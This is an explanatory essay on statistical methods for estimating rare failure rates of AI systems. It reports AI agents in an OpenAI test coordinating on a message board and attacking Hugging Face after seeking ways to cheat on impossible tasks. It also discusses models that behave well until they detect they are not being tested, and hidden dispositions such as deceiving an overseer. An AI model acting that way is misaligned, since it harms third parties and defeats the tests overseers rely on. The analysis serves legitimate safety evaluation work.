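A straight line on this scale has a simple meaning. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent in the probability shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a factor of 2/3, and the line continues in the same way:

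| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Small errors in the slope can greatly change the estimate. If the true factor is 0.75, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a failure probability of 0.6%, but if the factor is 0.6, that probability will be 3.6%. With only ten points, one unusual prompt can easily change the slope that much.

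Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for extremes such as floods and record temperatures, justifies the line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the line is straight far enough out in the tail. Jones and colleagues give informal reasons for expecting this family and show that it often fits. When they estimated p by repeated sampling, many but not all of the tails were roughly straight.

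To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. In most of the experiments, the failure event was one fixed sentence containing harmful information. A single calculation gives the exact probability that a model will write a given sentence, so the researchers could measure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. But these probabilities exclude the many other ways of giving the same information.

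Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, deployment sizes and models, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method still did better than the obvious alternative of fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It was also less likely to be too optimistic, with underestimates in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the bell curve.

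A smaller experiment used a more realistic definition of failure, counting a sampled answer as a failure if it contained a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. The experiment covered subjects on which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, produced the information often enough for it to appear in a few hundred answers per prompt.

These estimates assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because one model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they point out that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. If people start sharing a new jailbreak a month after release, the ten worst prompts from before the release contain no information about it.

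The line's forecast can be wrong even without such a shift. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is of a kind that always fails, for reasons unrelated to the other prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts and forecasts a gentle rise. The method works only if the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst prompts in the test. The travel company's chatbot has no gradual tail, because it fails half the time on leap-day bookings and never on ordinary ones.

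Angell and colleagues ran a related test with their own estimates of p(x). They put 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests in a test set and successfully predicted how the worst of the remaining 70% would behave. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost all of the 309 original requests had rewordings in both sets. They therefore showed that one can forecast behavior on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting behavior on new requests.

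### Estimating from the model's internals

Both methods so far need actual failures or near misses, but for some kinds of failure neither can be found. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular string, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that string as zero. Yet anyone who understands how the function scrambles its input can estimate the probability at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

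Wu and Hilton, of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, are concerned about such cases because a model could behave well until its input contains some sign that it is no longer in a test. If testers can't guess the sign, they can't sample inputs that contain it. Wu and Hilton call the general task low probability estimation. Given a model and an exactly specified input distribution, the task is to estimate the probability that the output has an exactly specified property, when that probability is too small for random sampling to measure.

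Their experiments used very small transformers with one, two and four layers, while current language models have dozens or more. The inputs were random strings of text pieces from eight simple distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words, with each piece drawn independently. A "failure" occurred when the model rated a particular target piece as the most likely to come next. They obtained the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then chose 256 target pieces per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

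Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produce the target. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not search for such inputs. It records the model's internal signal just before the output for each of 65,536 random inputs, then splits each signal into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives about 4.3 billion artificial signals, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

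Suppose the target comes out only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. In 65,536 runs, each part will be unusual about six or seven times, probably never together. QLD in effect multiplies the two rates to get one in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent. But the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000, if the parts always become unusual together, or as low as zero, if they never do. QLD constructs the split so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

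In the 2024 results, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and all three beat random sampling. Before scoring, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real system doesn't have. They did this partly because many estimates were zero and their scoring rule doesn't work with zeros.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. For the rarest targets, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. QLD never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets.

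They also tried a new method based on splitting, an older technique that approaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the samples entering each stage pass it, nine stages give a probability of (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. After each stage, the method copies the survivors and varies them slightly to keep the number of samples up. Parulekar and Liu applied this to internal signals, which, unlike text, can vary smoothly. Because the method draws signals from a fitted distribution and not from actual inputs, any error in the fit carries over to its estimates. This made some estimates far too low, especially for inputs made of hexadecimal characters.

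Which method did better depended on the scoring rule. Under a rule that penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same factor about equally, splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and at least roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's rule penalizes underestimates more. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so an estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4 and one ten times too low gets 6.7. QLD won under that rule because it tends to overestimate. For deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough, a method that errs on the high side may well be the better choice, as long as the person reading the estimate knows that it does.

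*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, describes a method that calculates how a network transforms a whole distribution of inputs, without using any samples. The method was substantially more efficient than random sampling for one class of simple networks. Those networks have random weights and haven't been trained, so the result is still far from covering a chatbot. The paper also mentions an unproved conjecture that such a calculation can always match or beat any other method of estimation.

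This line of work does not yet give a failure rate for a deployed system. Real failures usually involve long answers or a series of actions, and Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular piece of text could filter it out. They suggest using a second model to generate realistic inputs and another model's verdict to define the failure event, such as whether it finds a bug in the code. Both extensions would make the sample space exact, but the estimate would depend on how well those models imitate real users and judges.

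### Inputs with no weight

In the reweighted estimate, a failure on prompt x has weight P(x) / Q(x), so it adds nothing to the estimate if P(x) is zero. For example, suppose P is based on last year's text-only traffic, and a tester sampling from Q discovers that the chatbot reveals other customers' addresses when someone uploads a certain kind of file. The failure gets zero weight because P assigns zero probability to file uploads. It makes sense to report such a failure separately, without a rate, until someone can estimate how often users will upload those files.

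The other methods have the same gap. The straight line describes only prompts from the distribution that supplied the ten highest scores, and QLD makes its artificial signals by recombining signals from the chosen inputs. A deployment simulation replays only what people have already asked.

Wu and Hilton discuss a partial remedy for the case where a model fails only when it sees a particular sign. The tester would make the input distribution "wide enough" to give every input that could occur in deployment at least a tiny probability, and would define the failure so strictly that the model could never trigger it by accident. The resulting estimate would be a probability under the wide distribution and would have to be converted before it applied to deployment. If some input is a trillion times as likely in deployment as under the wide distribution, a real failure rate of one in 10,000 could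 appear in the estimate as one in 10¹⁶, which is ten million times smaller than the smallest probability in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

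## Moving from one trial to a whole deployment

Suppose a chatbot fails on one query in a million. Whether that is rare enough depends on its exposure, which is the number of trials in its deployment. A chatbot that answers 1,000 queries in its lifetime will probably never fail, while one that answers a million a day will fail about once a day.

For a claim about a whole deployment rather than a single query, each outcome in the sample space is the full sequence of results, from the first query to the last. The event "no failures" contains one such sequence, and "more than ten failures" contains many. The failure rate per query isn't enough to determine the probabilities of these events, because it doesn't specify how the results depend on one another.

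The expected number of failures is the exposure times the average rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* lists independent responses as an assumption of this formula, but expected values add whether or not the trials are independent. Independence affects how far the actual number of failures may stray from the expected one. The paper notes that shared state or temporary server problems could correlate responses and make its uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

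### Two deployments with the same average rate

Two deployments each handle a million queries, with an average failure rate of one in a million. In the first, queries fail independently, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 63%. In the second, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a flaw that makes each query fail with probability 1 in 1,000, and it never fails without the flaw.

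| | Independent failures | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate per query | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |

If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the first deployment is over 600 times as dangerous. If each failure does limited damage but many at once would overwhelm whoever has to deal with them, the second is worse. Insurers worry about the second case. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could handle one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims.

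In the second deployment, a finished model either has the flaw or doesn't, so its failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or zero, not one in a million. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is either the share of models from a development process that have the flaw or an assessor's uncertainty about this model. Testing can reduce that uncertainty, because a flawed model has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A test with no failures therefore lowers the probability of the flaw to about 1 in 20,000 and the expected number of failures in the next million queries from 1 to 0.05. In the first deployment, where the failure rate is one in a million, the same result leaves the expected number at 1.

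Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the general form of the second case:

chance of no failure in n trials = c + (1 − c) · (1 − q)^n

Here c is the probability that the software has no fault that could cause the failure, and q is the failure probability per trial if it has one. The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, which matters when n is very large. Commercial aircraft are required to be safe enough that no catastrophic failure is expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, perhaps a billion flights. If flights fail independently, a 99% chance of no such failure in a billion flights requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per flight. But if there is a 99% chance that the software has no such fault, the chance of no failure is at least 99% for any number of flights.

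It is difficult to justify a value for c. Rushby and colleagues proposed an experiment that would ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had passed certain checks would ever fail for a given reason, but the proposal supplied no measured values. Justifying a value is even harder for a chatbot because it samples its answers, so for most kinds of failure nobody can seriously claim a probability of exactly zero. The formula fits faults that can be completely absent, such as a bug in one tool.

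Dependence between trials can also make failures come in short bursts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did. If that second probability is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. With an average failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures in a million queries is still 1, but the chance of any failure is only about 10%.

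### Where dependence comes from

All conversations with a model use the same weights, but this alone doesn't make their results dependent. If the tester knows the failure rate and queries arrive independently, one user's failure doesn't change the odds for the next. The shared weights matter when many users send similar inputs at the same time. Suppose a news event leads 50,000 people to ask the same question on one day and the model always gets it wrong. The result is 50,000 failures, whereas 50,000 human advisers would have given a mixture of right and wrong answers. A bad edit to the system prompt or a wrong entry in a database that every copy uses also causes many failures at once.

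Using models from several companies helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one leaderboard's data, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. On questions with four options, random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. As with the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, multiplying two models' error rates could greatly understate how often they fail together.

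*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a more striking result, but it is weaker evidence. It compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions resolve "yes", two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1 have an error correlation of 0.75. The models may well share blind spots, but these correlations can't establish that they do.

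*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. It recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking that measure against failures that matter for the use in question.

Attackers make trials dependent when they reuse methods that work. Suppose 1,000 attackers try one after another to get past a chatbot's safeguards, each with a 0.1% chance of finding a way. If they keep their methods secret, the expected number of successes is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If the first to succeed publishes a method that works for everyone after that, the chance of at least one success is still 63%, but the expected number rises to about 368. The developer can reduce the expected number by fixing the fault quickly, but this doesn't reduce the chance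 of at least one success.

### Agents that act together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

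If the 1,200 agents were independent trials, their 58% participation rate would have a 95% interval of about 56% to 61%. That interval is far too narrow, because the agents influenced one another. Participation on the message board climbed quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but did not check the results carefully. By this count, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

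Even a modest correlation between agents would leave little information in these numbers. By the design effect formula for repeated responses, a correlation of 0.1 would make 1,200 agents about as informative as ten independent ones. One incident is also not enough to estimate the correlation.

The failure rate also depends on the denominator. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 700 is 3.5% of them. Many of the agents on the board had started looking for ways to cheat after OpenAI unintentionally gave them impossible tasks, so they were not a random sample of all the agents launched. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for a product.

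If the goal is to estimate the probability of another such attack, one trial is an entire evaluation with all its agents, and one such trial failed in July. Testing agents one at a time would not substitute for more of these trials. METR believes that the group reached milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. A thousand agents that would never carry out such an attack in isolation might therefore do so regularly if they could communicate. So the evaluator has to run whole groups and specify the group's size and means of communication as part of the configuration.

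Shared infrastructure can also cause the same thing to happen to many agents at once. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. A count of agents that failed to finish a task would have included hundreds of failures with a single cause.

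### Increasing the exposure in stages

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion flights before it enters service. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs in that period, that experience becomes evidence for safety in the next period, when the fleet is larger.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software is fault-free, and it has completed 1,000 flights without a failure. The formula above then gives at least a 97.4% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 flights, however likely faulty software is to fail on each flight. For the next million flights, the guarantee is only about 90%, hardly more than the assessor's initial confidence. But after 2,000 flights without a failure, the 97.4% guarantee covers the next 2,000, so the total number of flights can double at each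 stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for driverless cars, in which the rules for expanding a deployment depend on a lower bound of this kind.

A chatbot developer can do something similar by releasing a model to 1% of users first. The early trials are evidence about the later ones only if both come from the same process. Volunteers who sign up for a preview may use the model differently from the general public, and a month without failures among a few users is little evidence about how the model will handle attackers who start targeting it once it is popular.

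### Changes after release

When the failure rate changes during a deployment, the expected number of failures is the sum of each period's exposure times its failure rate. Suppose a chatbot answers a million queries a month. Its failure rate is one in a million for 11 months and one in 10,000 for the month after a bad update. The expected number of failures for the year is 11 + 100 = 111, and 90% of them fall in the month after the update.

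The mix of inputs can change without any update to the system. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes counting the inputs of each kind across all running copies of a system and using the totals to keep the operational profile current. Pooling the counts reveals a change sooner than watching one copy does, but adding new counts to old ones can hide the change. If a log of 10 million prompts is 5% medical, and 15% of the next 100,000 prompts are medical, the combined share is still only 5.1%. Recent inputs therefore need extra weight or a separate count.

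Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, turn such monitoring into a running estimate of how often an image-recognition system is right. The difficulty is that nobody labels the images arriving in use. Their method therefore relies on a detector that flags images unlike the training data, which they call shifted. It has three steps:

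1. Before release, measure the system's failure rate on ordinary images and on shifted ones, and measure the detector's error rates.
2. In use, record the share of recent images that the detector flags, and correct it for the detector's errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The result is an estimate of the shift rate, s.
3. Calculate the failure rate as s × (rate on shifted images) + (1 − s) × (rate on ordinary images).

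One system identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It was wrong on 9% of test images from familiar cameras and 69% of those from unfamiliar cameras. Suppose a detector that flags images from unfamiliar cameras classifies 89% of each kind correctly, and it flags 20% of recent images. The estimated shift rate is (0.20 − 0.11) / (0.89 − 0.11), or about 12%. Weighting the two error rates accordingly gives an estimated failure rate of 16%, rather than the 9% measured on familiar cameras.

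Using a larger number of recent images makes the estimate of that shift rate more precise but slower to respond to change. Its standard error is about five percentage points with 100 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. If the detector were right only 61% of the time, as the best one was on one of the datasets, the same fluctuation in flags on 100 images would raise the standard error to about 18 points.

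Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets by mixing shifted images into a stream at known rates. The estimated accuracy was typically within one to ten percentage points of the truth. This was usually no better than assuming the ordinary test accuracy when shifts were rare, but often at least ten times closer when they were common. These errors are acceptable for a system that fails on a tenth of its inputs, but far too large for checking a claim of one failure in 10,000.

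They also attached costs to the outcomes for a system that finds polyps, which are growths, in images of the bowel. In their illustrative figures, a correct detection costs $635, a missed polyp $6,735, and having a clinician check every image about $1,925 per patient. Without a detector, the system became more expensive than the clinician once more than about 40% of images were shifted. When a detector passed suspicious images to the clinician, that point rose to about 90%. But at high shift rates, where a warning mattered most, the method substantially underestimated the cost of the system without a detector.

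Such estimates go wrong partly because the images counted as "shifted" vary widely. The polyp system was right on 74% of images from one outside collection but only 33% from another, so an estimate calibrated on the first would be much too optimistic for the second. The method also treats the shift rate as constant within each window of recent images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did not test it on language models, though they suggest that safety filters could serve as detectors for them. Tracking several kinds of event separately, such as jailbreaks and unfamiliar topics, would require assuming that they occur independently.

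### When to estimate the rate again

Some changes require only new arithmetic, while others require new trials:

| What has changed | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|
| More queries of the same kinds | Recalculate the deployment's risk from the same rate per query |
| Known kinds of use have become more or less common | Reweight the failure rates for each kind |
| A new kind of input has appeared | Test the system on that kind |
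| The model, system prompt, tools or safeguards | Test the new configuration |
| Agents can now exchange information | Test groups of agents |
| Attackers are sharing a new method | Repeat the adversarial tests with that method |

A system's operation before an update can still provide evidence about how it will perform afterward. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites methods that apply such evidence to a changed driverless car, assuming the change was an improvement. For language models, that assumption needs its own evidence, because newer models have done worse than older ones on a sizeable minority of tasks.

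Rates can also drift for no known reason, as they did from week to week in OpenAI's traffic, so the evaluator needs a rule for retesting based on the failures themselves. Suppose the developer expects one failure a month and retests after any month with four or more. If failures are independent and the rate hasn't changed, 1.9% of months will trigger a retest, which gives about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If failures instead come in bursts averaging ten failures each, nearly three quarters of the bursts will trigger a retest even though the average rate is unchanged. Before concluding that the rate has risen, the developer should check whether the month's failures have a common cause.

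## Assigning a probability to a system deployed only once

The developer of the first AI agent to run a country's power grid can estimate many of its failure rates as before, by simulating thousands of grid operations and counting wrong decisions. But there is no series of trials for estimating the probability that the finished model has a dangerous disposition, such as a tendency to shut the grid down when it reads a certain message, or that the deployment will end in disaster. The model's weights are fixed, so it either has the disposition or doesn't, just as a glass is fragile or not before anyone drops it. The deployment will happen only once, and there have been no earlier ones like it.

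In the statement "There is a 1% chance that this model has a dangerous disposition", the 1% therefore can't be how often this model has one. It has to describe something else, such as other models or somebody's knowledge, and theories of probability differ on what that is.

### Frequentists on single cases

Venn's *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, gave an early and full account of probability as frequency. In this account, probability describes long series rather than single cases. Individual outcomes are irregular, but their proportions stabilize as the series grows. Venn also gave an early example of the reference class problem. He supposed that living in Madeira harms most Englishmen but helps most people with tuberculosis, and an Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups.

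Richard von Mises was stricter. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, first published in German in 1928, he defined probability only for a "collective", a long sequence in which the share of each outcome approaches a limit that stays the same for any subsequence chosen without looking at the outcomes. An insurer can state the death rate of the 40-year-old men it insures, but von Mises held that "probability of death" has no meaning for one particular man, however much the insurer knows about his health. On his view, the grid agent's 1% would also have no meaning until someone specified the collective.

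As a compromise, Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist and treating the result as a bet on the single case. For the grid agent, the classes with reliable statistics are so wide that they include chatbots and spam filters.

### Hájek's objections

The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued against two versions of frequentism. *"Mises Redux" — Redux* (Hájek 1996) criticizes finite frequentism, which defines an event's probability as the share of actual cases in which it happens. Under this definition, a coin that is tossed once and then melted down has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin tossed only three times can't be fair. The grid agent's probability of disaster is also 0 or 1, and nobody can know which until the deployment is over. If the developer cancels the release, the probability doesn't exist, even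 though a high estimate of it may have been the reason for cancelling.

Hypothetical frequentism avoids this by defining an event's probability as how often it would happen if the trial were repeated forever. Hájek, in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*, objects that nobody can observe such a sequence and that there may be no fact about what it would contain. The limiting frequency also depends on the order of the trials. An infinite sequence that alternates between failure and success has a failure rate of 1/2. Because it contains infinitely many of each, the same outcomes can be rearranged so that two successes follow every failure, which gives a failure rate of 1/3.

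*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* defends frequentism by arguing that a hypothetical frequency can be a useful but inexact description of probability, even if it isn't what probability really is. That is good enough for a chatbot with millions of conversations, because its actual failure frequency is already close to the frequency in an imagined infinite sequence. The grid agent is deployed only once, so it has only the imagined sequence, and whoever imagines it must decide what changes between repetitions. If nothing changes, every repetition ends the same way, but if the weather, the operators and the attackers vary, the frequency depends on how much each of them varies.

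### Propensities, evidence and belief

Karl Popper proposed the propensity view in the 1950s partly to make sense of single cases. A long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time might include a few throws of a fair die. The frequency of sixes in the series is about 1/4, but the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is clearly 1/6. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the physical set-up that produces an outcome, so even a set-up that operates once can have a propensity of 1/6.

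The propensity interpretation suits a language model that samples its answers, because each response comes from a real chance process. It doesn't help with the disposition, because once training has ended, no chance process remains that could give the model the disposition or remove it. The training process may have had a 1% propensity to produce models with the disposition, but the finished model's propensity to have it is 0 or 1. Propensities are also hard to measure without repeating the set-up, which means relying on frequencies again.

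In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the other interpretations have their own versions of the frequentist's difficulty:

| Interpretation | What a probability is | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | The share of cases in which the event happens | The class of cases |
| Classical | The share of equally possible cases | How to divide the possibilities into cases |
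| Logical | How strongly the evidence supports a claim | The evidence, and the language for stating it |
| Propensity | The strength of a set-up's tendency | The description of the set-up |
| Subjective | A person's degree of belief | The information that should govern the belief |

Some versions avoid the choice, but Hájek thinks they say too little as a result. For example, a subjectivist may require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. A person can meet that requirement whether they give the grid agent a 1% or a 60% chance of disaster, but then nobody else has a reason to act on the number. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why probability should guide decisions.

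His remedy is to treat conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. An assessor who reports a belief about the grid agent rather than a frequency then still has to state what that belief is conditional on, just as a tester has to describe the process behind a failure rate.

### Counting other training runs

A frequentist can still try to find a series that contains the grid agent, such as the set of models that the same training recipe could have produced. "A 1% chance of a dangerous disposition" then means that one training run in 100 produces a model with that disposition.

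Training runs differ in ways that matter. Fraser and colleagues found differences between random seeds in behaviour that ordinary tests can measure. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) reports a larger difference that the usual test did not detect. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on sentence pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer who had trained one copy and run only the standard test could not have known how well it would do on such pairs.

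So the population of training runs is real, but estimating a rate in it is expensive. By the zero-failure bound, it takes about 300 runs without the disposition to show that fewer than 1% of runs produce it. Researchers can train that many small models, but a company may complete only one full training run of a frontier model. Frequencies measured in small models may not apply to frontier models, since a disposition such as deceiving an overseer requires abilities that small models lack.

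If the tests can't detect the disposition in one model, they can't detect it in any of the 300, so a count of zero isn't evidence that the models lack it. The released model also may not be a random draw, because developers choose among checkpoints by their test results, which could favour models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

Even a perfect count of the training runs that produce the disposition would describe the training recipe, not the particular model the developer is about to release. If three of 300 runs produced the disposition, the developer could start with a 1% probability that this model has it, and would need Bayes' theorem to revise that figure after any test of the model.

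### Counting other deployments

Earlier releases are the other obvious series. If 40 previous AI systems went into use without a disaster, and the grid agent is a random draw from the same population, the 95% upper limit on its chance of disaster is 7.2%. If the class includes only agents that control physical infrastructure, there might be only three, which gives a limit of 63%. The wider class gives a lower limit, but its systems resemble the grid agent less. For a new kind of deployment, the closest class has no earlier releases, so the limit is 100%.

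*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* shows why choosing a reference class is easier when there are many cases to predict. Suppose two models disagree about 10,000 chatbot conversations, with one giving each a 1% chance of failure and the other 5%. Those conversations form a class, and anyone can count the failures in it. If 480 fail, the first model is badly wrong and its owner can correct it. Repeating this removes most large disagreements. The paper concludes that such statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for one individual. If two experts give the grid agent a 1% and a 5% chance of disaster, they disagree about a single case, and its outcome will be compatible with both numbers.

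### Judging the evaluator's method

In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, points out that a statistician may solve a thousand different problems in a career, each with its own unknown quantity. If the statistician uses a valid 95% method every time, about 95% of the resulting statements will be true. An evaluator can therefore use such a method on a unique system, because the 95% is the frequency of true statements among the evaluator's own conclusions and doesn't require similar deployments.

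A regulator who judges hundreds of unrelated products has good reason to want this guarantee, but it provides little information about any one product. For example, an absurd method could ignore the system and draw a random number to decide what to report. 95% of the time, it would report that the failure rate is between 0% and 100%, and the other 5% of the time, that it is below zero. This method would be right in exactly 95% of applications, yet anyone who read one of its reports could tell whether that report was true.

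Sensible methods don't have this defect, but they must work for every possible state of the system, which limits what they can establish about the grid agent. Suppose the model would produce the same test results with the same probabilities whether or not it had a hidden disposition. A method that rules out the disposition after clean tests would then do so equally often whether the disposition was present or absent. A valid method can wrongly rule it out at most 5% of the time when it is present, so it can also rule it out at most 5% of the time when it is absent. A frequentist can therefore usually report only that the model either has the disposition or doesn't, which gives the developer nothing to act on.

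### A probability for the unknown rate

Bayesians use probability to express an assessor's uncertainty, so they can assign a probability to a fixed but unknown fact. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the nuclear risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick (1981) combined this use of probability with frequencies. They used "frequency" to mean the result of repeating an action many times, if necessary only in a thought experiment. A probability then expresses how sure the assessor is about that frequency. They called the combination "probability of frequency".

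For example, an assessor may be 90% sure that a system fails once in 10,000 uses and give a 10% chance to once in 100. The chance that the next use fails is the average of the two rates, weighted by the assessor's confidence:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

About 92% of this risk comes from the less likely possibility. An assessor asked only for a best guess would have answered 0.0001, which leaves out nearly all of the risk.

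The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to update the weights after testing. Each weight, which is the probability of one possible rate, is multiplied by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the test results. The assessor then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The weights before the test are called the prior, and those afterwards are called the posterior.

Much can depend on the prior. Suppose an assessor claims complete ignorance and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After N clean trials, the chance that the next n are clean too is

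(N + 1) / (N + n + 1)

which is a special case of a formula given by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. With 1,000 clean trials behind them, the assessor should expect another 1,000 clean trials with a probability of 50%. Statisticians have another standard prior for ignorance, named after Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. It gives 71%. Neither assessor claimed to know anything, and they saw the same data.

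### Taking the worst prior

Few engineers can state a full prior, but many can say how confident they are in a single bound. Bishop and colleagues, in their 2011 paper on conservative claims, examine experts' habit of reasoning along the lines of "I'm 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, so let's treat it as certainly below 1 in 1,000". Conservative Bayesian inference checks this step by finding the worst prior consistent with that 99% confidence.

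Let y be the stated limit, here 0.00001, and x the remaining doubt, here 0.01. The expert has said nothing about how bad the system is if the statement is wrong. Before any tests, the worst case is that it then always fails and otherwise fails at exactly the limit. The chance that the next trial fails is

(1 − x) · y + x = 1.001%

This is ten times the 1 in 1,000 that the expert wanted to claim, and almost all of it comes from the doubt.

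Clean trials help quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. Suppose the system's true failure probability is some larger number q. The chance that it passes n trials and then fails the next one is q(1 − q)^n. This chance is small if q is tiny, because the failure is unlikely, and also if q is large, because the system probably won't pass all n trials. It is highest at q = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(e · n), with e ≈ 2.718.

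Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a failure after n clean trials as

P(n clean trials, then a failure) / P(n clean trials)

The top is at most about (1 − x) · y + x/(e · n). The bottom is at least (1 − x) · (1 − y)^n, which is close to 1 − x when n · y is small. Dividing one by the other gives

chance that the next trial fails ≤ about y + x / [(1 − x) · e · n]

The doubt now shrinks in proportion to the number of clean trials. Calculated without the approximations, the limits for the expert in the example are:

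| Clean trials | Highest chance that the next trial fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
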